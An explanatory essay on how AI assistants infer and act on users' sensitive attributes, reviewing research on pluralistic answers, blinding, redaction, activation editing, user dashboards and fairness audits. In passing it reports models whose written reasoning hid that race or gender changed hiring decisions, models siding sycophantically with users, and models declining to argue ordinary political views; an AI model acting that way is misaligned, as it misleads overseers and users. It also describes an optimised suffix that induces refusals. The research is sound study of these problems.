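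Models ask too few clarifying questions by default. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognised an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but otherwise overwhelmingly answered without asking what the user meant. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) points out that a model that decides to ask must also find a helpful question, use the reply and stop at the right time. The sample question above borrows its format from Zheng and colleagues, who gave each option a benefit and a downside so that people could see the trade-offs.

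### Objections to answering without a profile

#### The answers are too long

Sorensen and colleagues concede that covering the range of views takes a long answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that ordinary training already leads models to combine in one longer reply what they would otherwise have said across several.

But a longer answer doesn't necessarily cover more views. When Fu and colleagues removed the model's reward for avoiding repetition, its answers kept growing during training but matched the reference views no better (53.9 against 54.6 on the questions with the fewest views). Different views can also lead to the same next step. Whether the woman leans towards going or staying, she should probably find out what her father wants, so an assistant can open with that and give each view a sentence.

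#### Some questions have a right answer

Giving both sides of a settled question misleads people. Sorensen and colleagues try to prevent this by separating correct answers, which someone can conclusively verify or nearly everyone accepts, from reasonable ones, which have suggestive evidence or the support of "significant swaths of the population". They would have a model give a range of reasonable answers only when a question has no correct one. They also suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that models were bad at this in 2024.

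The definition has a weakness, because many people believe false things. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions include one about which conspiracy theory is likely to be true. A model could lose points there for being accurate, since the people it corrects won't feel represented. Evidence should decide factual questions however many people disagree. An assistant can apply this within a single answer by stating the cost of residential care as a fact and giving the range of views on whether a daughter ought to pay for it or provide the care herself.

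#### Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable

Wu and Bodhwani note that a list of reasonable views depends on who proposed the views and who judged them. An American sample might include few people who think a married daughter should never live far from her parents, while a sample from another country might include many.

*POW* (2025), an audit of political positions, found that most of the models it covered would not or could not argue for authoritarian views, or for views that combine free markets with social liberty. Most would argue for positions to the left of their defaults. A developer might defend refusing to argue for authoritarian views, but excluding free-market liberalism is hard to justify because it is an ordinary position in many democracies.

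Another approach is to consider the people a decision affects. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to identify the people with a stake in a conflict, simulate whether each would accept a given reply, and prefer replies that nobody vetoed. In one test, the model received each side's account of the same quarrel. It cleared both narrators of blame 62.9% of the time before training and 26.6% afterwards. With this method, the assistant would at least consider the father when answering the woman. But a veto suits cases where the user may be wronging someone. In her case, one person might veto going and another might veto staying, which would leave the assistant with nothing to say. The model also invents the stakeholders' opinions, so it could stereotype the father instead of her.

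An assistant can answer the woman without resolving any of this, since any sensible list would include both going and staying. Disputes about which borderline views to include matter more in politics, where a developer can publish the sources of its list, draw on surveys from several countries, and let users add missing views.

#### A uniform default is not neutral

The sample default is for the woman to take the job if her father can manage. That puts her career first unless something stands in the way, and many people would start from the opposite presumption. Guan and colleagues cite the broader worry that a single standard for everyone imposes its makers' values. The worry is well founded, because models' answers in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues tended to be secular and individualist.

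The objection still applies when a model declines to recommend anything. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models discussed dilemmas with people and left the decision to them. On average, people's value priorities still shifted temporarily towards personal concerns with all three models. Participants rated the conversations favourably, and their ratings didn't reflect the shift. The dilemmas weren't their own, so the effect on someone like the woman could be larger or smaller.

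An answer can also seem neutral because it leaves out some people's views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models whose answers covered more views tended to seem more politically slanted to people (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). With only seven models, this correlation could easily be due to chance, but it makes sense that a bland centrist answer would offend few people even though it represents few people's views.

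So the objection is right that no default is neutral. A builder can still reduce the harm by choosing a default that keeps options open, such as asking the employer for two weeks, and by randomizing which view comes first. The builder can also measure which values a model favors. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) does this by identifying the values behind each option in real dilemmas posted online and recording which options models choose.

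Guessing who the user is wouldn't remove the lean either. It would give different users different leans, and the woman couldn't tell which one she got. When everyone gets the same default, a newspaper or a mosque can ask her question, see that the answer favours the job, and complain to the company on behalf of everyone the answer doesn't suit.

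## Keeping guesses out of the answer and checking the result

An assistant with one default for everyone may still change its advice when the woman with the job offer mentions Friday prayers. Telling it to ignore her religion doesn't remove the mention from the conversation, and the model's activations may still encode what it suggests about her. Developers can accept that encoding and aim only to keep cues to a sensitive attribute from changing the answer when her request and declared preferences stay the same.

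### Telling the model to ignore the attribute

An instruction is easy to write, so it is the obvious first thing to try. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested instructions on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote each case for two genders and four races, and once more with neither to get the model's truly blind decision. The table shows the average distance from that decision in log-odds. A distance of 1.1 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 75%.

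| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a rewritten case that omits them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. But they also reduced some of the average differences between groups, so a company that checked only averages might have thought the instructions were working.

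The table probably exaggerates the damage. The blind answers seem to have come from prompts without the extra instruction, and an instruction about discrimination can make a model more likely to say yes to everyone. Adding it to both versions would have been fairer. Distances in log-odds also look large when a probability is already near 0% or 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% is a distance of 2.3, but it rarely changes a decision. The results support the claim that instructions are unreliable more strongly than the claim that they do harm.

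Other work on hiring supports that reading. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neither of two prompts meant to reduce gender bias did so consistently. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that, with anti-bias instructions and little context, the open models they tested favoured Black and white candidates almost equally. When they kept the same instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small's gap between the two groups grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. A developer should therefore test an instruction inside the full prompt the finished product will use.

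Those decisions concerned job applicants and borrowers rather than the user. Christian and Mazor also gave the models 60 disputes between the user and somebody else, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning. GPT-4.1 leaned towards whichever side the user claimed, but when told not to be sycophantic, it leaned against the user. Telling the assistant to disregard the woman's faith might overcorrect in a similar way, for instance by making it play down family duty, which many secular people also value.

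### Hiding the cue from the model

Christian and Mazor gave each of two models an answer from a fresh copy of itself that had seen only a redacted version of the case. Both models mostly adopted that answer, and race and gender no longer had a significant effect. Redacting the case within the same conversation had worked much less well, probably because the model could still read the original.

The models were less reliable when they had to redact the details and consult a copy themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself in only 24% of cases, and a third of those requests still contained gendered pronouns. A developer would do better to make redaction a separate step and check what it removes. The model may also overrule the blind copy. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of blind answers that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't.

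For the woman's question, a redacted version could replace "Friday prayers" with "a weekly commitment". That keeps the fact that her father relies on her for lifts, but it loses the reason to look for a mosque near the new job. One copy of the model, given only the redacted message, could choose which options to present and in what order, and a second copy, given the full message, could then add practical details such as the mosque. This requires an extra call to the model, and a tester would have to check that the second copy doesn't reorder the options.

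Redaction also removes only the cues that somebody thought of. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A year of the woman's messages would contain many more such clues, most of them harder to spot.

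#### Rewriting on the user's side

Users could also rewrite their messages before sending them. Dash and colleagues, who studied what ChatGPT stores in memory, built a tool called Attribution Shield to help. It warns users what an assistant might remember from a message and suggests a less personal version. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

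The researchers report that over 94% of rewritten queries, or roughly 34 of about 36, prevented attribution to the user. They showed GPT-4o each original query with its rewrite and asked which was more "privacy preserving", meaning that it attributed less to the user's own actions. A rewrite could be judged more private and still expose the user, since someone who asks how to quit cannabis may well be trying to quit. The result shows that the tool made messages less personal, but it doesn't show that an assistant could no longer draw the inference.

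The researchers judged that the answers remained useful for 87% to 91% of rewritten queries, depending on the version of the tool. The answer to the woman's question would probably lose more of its usefulness than most. A rewrite such as "Should people move away from elderly parents for work?" protects her privacy but leaves out the distance, her father's age and the fact that he lives alone.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, designed a defence against a different threat, a stranger who feeds somebody's posts to a model and asks it to profile the writer. The first part of the defence, TRACE, rewrites the text:

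1. A small model reads the text with a question about, say, the writer's location. The software picks out the words that received most of the model's attention.
2. A larger model guesses the location and explains its reasoning step by step.
3. A model rewrites the parts of the text on which that reasoning depends, and the process repeats.

The other part, RPS, leaves the text unchanged and adds a string of characters at the end. The software finds the string by trial and error, in up to 10,000 attempts. It keeps changes that raise the probability that a model asked about the writer will begin its reply with "I" and then "cannot" or "apologize". RPS requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers used it only on open models.

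With both parts, the open models guessed correctly less than 5% of the time, down from around 50%. Much of that drop came from refusals, and an attacker who replaced them with random guesses would still be right about 13% to 16% of the time. On GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where only TRACE was possible, accuracy fell from 57–71% to 24–42%.

TRACE protected some attributes much better than others. On Llama 2 13B, it cut correct guesses of location from 74% to 7%, but correct guesses of income only from 51% to 41% and of gender from 79% to 53%. If the test had similar numbers of men and women, though, 53% is only slightly better than random guessing. Religion wasn't among the eight attributes in that comparison.

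The rewritten text lost some meaning or readability. A language model rated its usefulness at 81 out of 100 when GPT-3.5 did the rewriting and 87 when GPT-4o did. RPS kept the text almost unchanged, but Yan, Liang and colleagues tested its added string against prompts for profiling a writer, not against requests for help. A string that makes a model output "I cannot" might also stop it from answering the woman's question. The string could help her protect a public post, but it is poorly suited to a conversation with an assistant.

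#### What rewriting does to language and dialect

Thoroughly rewriting messages to hide sensitive attributes can also remove cues that users want an assistant to act on. For example, a message in Urdu or Nigerian Pidgin hints at where its writer comes from. A company could hide this by translating every message into standard English first, but the translation would lose some of the meaning, and the user might get her answer in the wrong language. The language someone writes in is good evidence of the language she wants to read but poor evidence of how much she values her career, so an assistant can reply in Urdu and still give the same advice it would give in English.

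### Changing the model's activations

A developer who can edit a model's activations can leave the user's words as they are. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried this on the models that had let stereotyped hobbies override what users said about themselves. They multiplied their probe's weights for one group by a number N and added the result to the activations in ten layers, which pushed the model towards representing the user as a member of that group.

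Steering the models towards the identity the user had stated worked well. After six rounds of conflicting stereotypes, the models gave the stated group the highest probability in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. But steering towards "no information" when the user had stated nothing generally failed. When asked for something like a story about the user's culture, the models named the stereotyped group more often than before. The probe had learned "no information" from openings such as "Hello, can I ask you some questions?", so that direction may have represented a bland greeting more than the absence of a guess.

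The failure matters here because the woman hasn't stated her religion. The successful version has a drawback too, because steering made models mention the stated group more. As N rose, the answers degenerated until they contained only the group's name. A user who once said she was Muslim might not want that fact brought into advice about work.

#### Removing a direction

Instead of adding a direction, a developer can take one out. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations on texts about Black people and on texts about white people, and took the direction u from one average to the other. They then changed every activation v to

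v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. If texts about one group average 3 along this direction and texts about the other average 1, every text gets a value of 2. The model then receives the same signal along that line whoever the candidate is.

They did the same for gender. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from simple invented cases, yet using them also reduced the bias that college affiliations had caused. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers. The experiments covered only two races and two genders, and religion would probably need several directions because there are many religions.

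In their experiments with film recommendations, Yan and colleagues removed the average difference that a group's cues made to the model's activations. In one test on Qwen3-8B, this reduced the share of films associated with the user's apparent race by 13 percentage points, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. They report that removal worked up to 9.2 times as well on that model as a prompt to ignore demographics. In the 9.2 case, the prompt had very little effect (0.006 on their scale, against 0.055 for removal).

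They got these results at five times the strength needed to delete the signal, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as large. The model may therefore be steering away from a stereotype instead of ignoring it. The edit also often changed more than they intended. Across three models, films associated with the target attribute became significantly less common in 7 of 18 settings, and films associated with the user's other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those. On Qwen3-8B, removing race also removed much of the adaptation to age. Yan and colleagues point out that a child may benefit from age-appropriate films, so deleting every trace of age could do harm.

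A changed answer also doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the attribute. Yan and colleagues didn't check whether a probe could still find it afterwards, and removing one direction can leave the same information in other patterns. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a method for removing more complicated traces and examines how much useful information is lost with them. The loss could be serious for dialect, because a model that can no longer distinguish dialects may also understand them less well.

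### Showing users the model's picture of them

Users could correct a model's guesses about them if they could see them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that put a live panel beside a chatbot running on Llama 2. The panel showed the model's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and social class, each with a confidence percentage. The user could lock any of these at a chosen value, and the chatbot would then rewrite its answer.

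In one test, a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, and the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's class to low, the chatbot said no direct flights were available. A user who saw only the second answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

Nineteen people tried the panel. They liked seeing the model's guesses and felt more in control, but 16 of them were students or researchers. The percentages may also have been weaker evidence about the model than they seemed, since simple word counts could predict the same attributes almost as well as the probes.

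A panel like this would put a guess about the woman's religion on a screen that other people might see. She would also have to disclose her religion to correct the guess, unless the panel let her choose "don't use this". People may also trust a chatbot more because it has a panel, whether or not the panel is accurate. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny (2025) tested an interface that showed people the personality traits of chatbots they had designed, and found that the interface significantly raised their trust. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes "Latent Mirror", a more ambitious successor to TalkTuner that would let users inspect and change a picture of them built from months of conversations. For now, the panel is probably more useful to developers, who can use it to find cases like the flights to Hawaii.

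#### Disclosing when identity shaped an answer

A company could instead have the assistant tell users when it has taken their identity into account. But the company can't rely on the model to detect this. Karvonen and Marks found 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its hiring decision when they changed only the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

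The software around the model has a record of what it gave the model. If it added a stored note about the user's religion to the prompt, it can tell the user and offer an answer without the note. This disclosure shows that the model received the note, but not whether the note changed the answer. To find that out, the company has to generate the answer again without the note and compare the two, which is practical for an occasional major decision but wasteful for every recipe. Leaving the note out of prompts about careers is simpler and makes the disclosure unnecessary.

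### Why equal averages are the wrong test

None of these methods works reliably enough to release without testing the result. In symbols, the target is

P(answer | request, declared preferences, cue) = P(answer | request, declared preferences)

for every cue to a sensitive attribute. The request includes any fact that bears on the task, so the assistant can still look for a mosque for the father. The preferences must be ones the user declared. If the assistant inferred "puts family first" from the prayers and the tester counted that as a preference, the guess would shape the answer and the test would miss it.

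Checking whether different groups get the same answers on average is easier, but it can fail an assistant that doesn't guess and pass one that does. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B tell an assistant that family comes first. The assistant offers a plan for staying near a parent to 80% of the people who say this and 30% of those who don't, whatever their group. Group A sees the plan 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of the time, and group B sees it 50% of the time. The second pair of rows shows an assistant that does guess.

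| Assistant and group | Said family comes first | Didn't say so | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing, group A | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| No guessing, group B | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Guessing, group A | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Guessing, group B | 80% | 30% | 50% |

An audit that compares group averages would fail the first assistant, which only did what people asked, and pass the second, which offers the plan less often to members of group A than to members of group B who said the same thing.

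Forcing the first assistant's averages to match would make the assistant worse. To raise group B's figure to 60% without changing what it offers people who put family first, it would have to offer the plan to 47% of the others in group B, compared with 30% of the others in group A. It could do that only by working out each person's group.

A gap between group averages is still a useful warning. It might mean that one group finds it harder to declare its preferences, perhaps because the settings page is only in English. The conditional test would miss that problem because it takes declared preferences as given.

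### How many answers to collect

A tester can apply the conditional test with counterfactual pairs, holding the declared preferences fixed and changing the cue. Suppose the assistant recommends staying in half its answers without the cue, and the tester wants to detect a change of five percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed in each arm is about

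n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Both arms together need 3,140 answers. Detecting a two-point change would take about 9,800 answers per arm, and with only 50 per arm the tester could reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more.

The tester should spread these answers over many different requests. Comparing the two versions of each request directly usually reduces the number of answers needed, while similarity among answers to the same request increases it. Testing many cues also produces false alarms, with one expected by chance in 20 comparisons at the 5% level. Setting a stricter level to prevent that raises the number of answers needed to roughly 3,000 per arm.

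Finding no significant difference doesn't show that there is none. If both arms come out at 50% with 1,570 answers each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 3.5 points either way. A company that wants to rule out a five-point effect should require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within five points of zero.

### A release checklist

An assistant could pass the test on its answers and still send the woman's religion to a job-search service. Salha-Galvan and Xu argue that an audit should therefore cover the whole system. They distinguish four ways in which it can expose someone:

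- It can retrieve or transmit more than the task needs.
- It can infer something sensitive.
- Its behaviour can let an observer work something out.
- Several harmless pieces can add up, as when a calendar entry, an old conversation and a few recommendations together reveal that someone is having medical treatment.

From this they derive four requirements for an audit. It should follow conversations over time, inspect what moves inside the system, look for indirect leaks, and measure usefulness alongside privacy. They argue for these requirements but don't test them. The checklist below applies them to an assistant like the woman's. Before the audit, the company should write down which facts the assistant may use, for what purpose, and who may receive them.

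| Part | What to check | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Vary names, dialects, topics and stored notes while keeping the request and declared preferences fixed. Use the product's full instructions. | A cue changes the advice by more than the limit set beforehand |
| Usefulness | Change a declared preference, the user's language or a relevant fact such as an allergy. | The answer doesn't change when it should |
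| Memory | Read what the assistant saves after long test conversations. Then delete a fact. | It saves a sensitive fact unasked, uses it for an unrelated task, or keeps a summary based on the deleted fact |
| Tools | Record everything the assistant retrieves and sends to other services. | A job search receives the user's religion or a relative's health |
| Logs | Search stored reasoning, analytics and error reports for guesses about users. | They contain guesses the company has no need to keep, or staff without a reason can read them |
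| Whole history | Simulate months of use, then have someone guess the user's attributes from the assistant's replies and actions alone. | The guesses beat the majority-class baseline for an attribute the user never asked the assistant to use |

The usefulness row prevents an assistant from passing by giving everyone the same paragraph. Such an assistant would never respond to a cue, but it would also ignore the woman if she said she wanted to stay near her father.

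A pass shows only that the tested cues had no detectable effect on the tested requests. The model may still have a representation of her religion. A subtler cue from her year of emails might still affect the answer, as might a combination of cues that are harmless one at a time. Passing each row separately doesn't guarantee that the parts are safe together, so the last row tests them over a long history. The company also needs to repeat the tests when it changes the model, its instructions or its tools, since a few lines from a careers page were enough to bring back a bias that had seemed gone.

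Salha-Galvan and Xu ask companies to be precise about what they claim. The claim "Our assistant does not infer your religion" goes beyond anything in the checklist. A company with good results could say that it tested 3,140 answers to questions about jobs and elderly parents, and ruled out that a user's mention of Friday prayers changed how often the assistant recommended staying by more than five percentage points.
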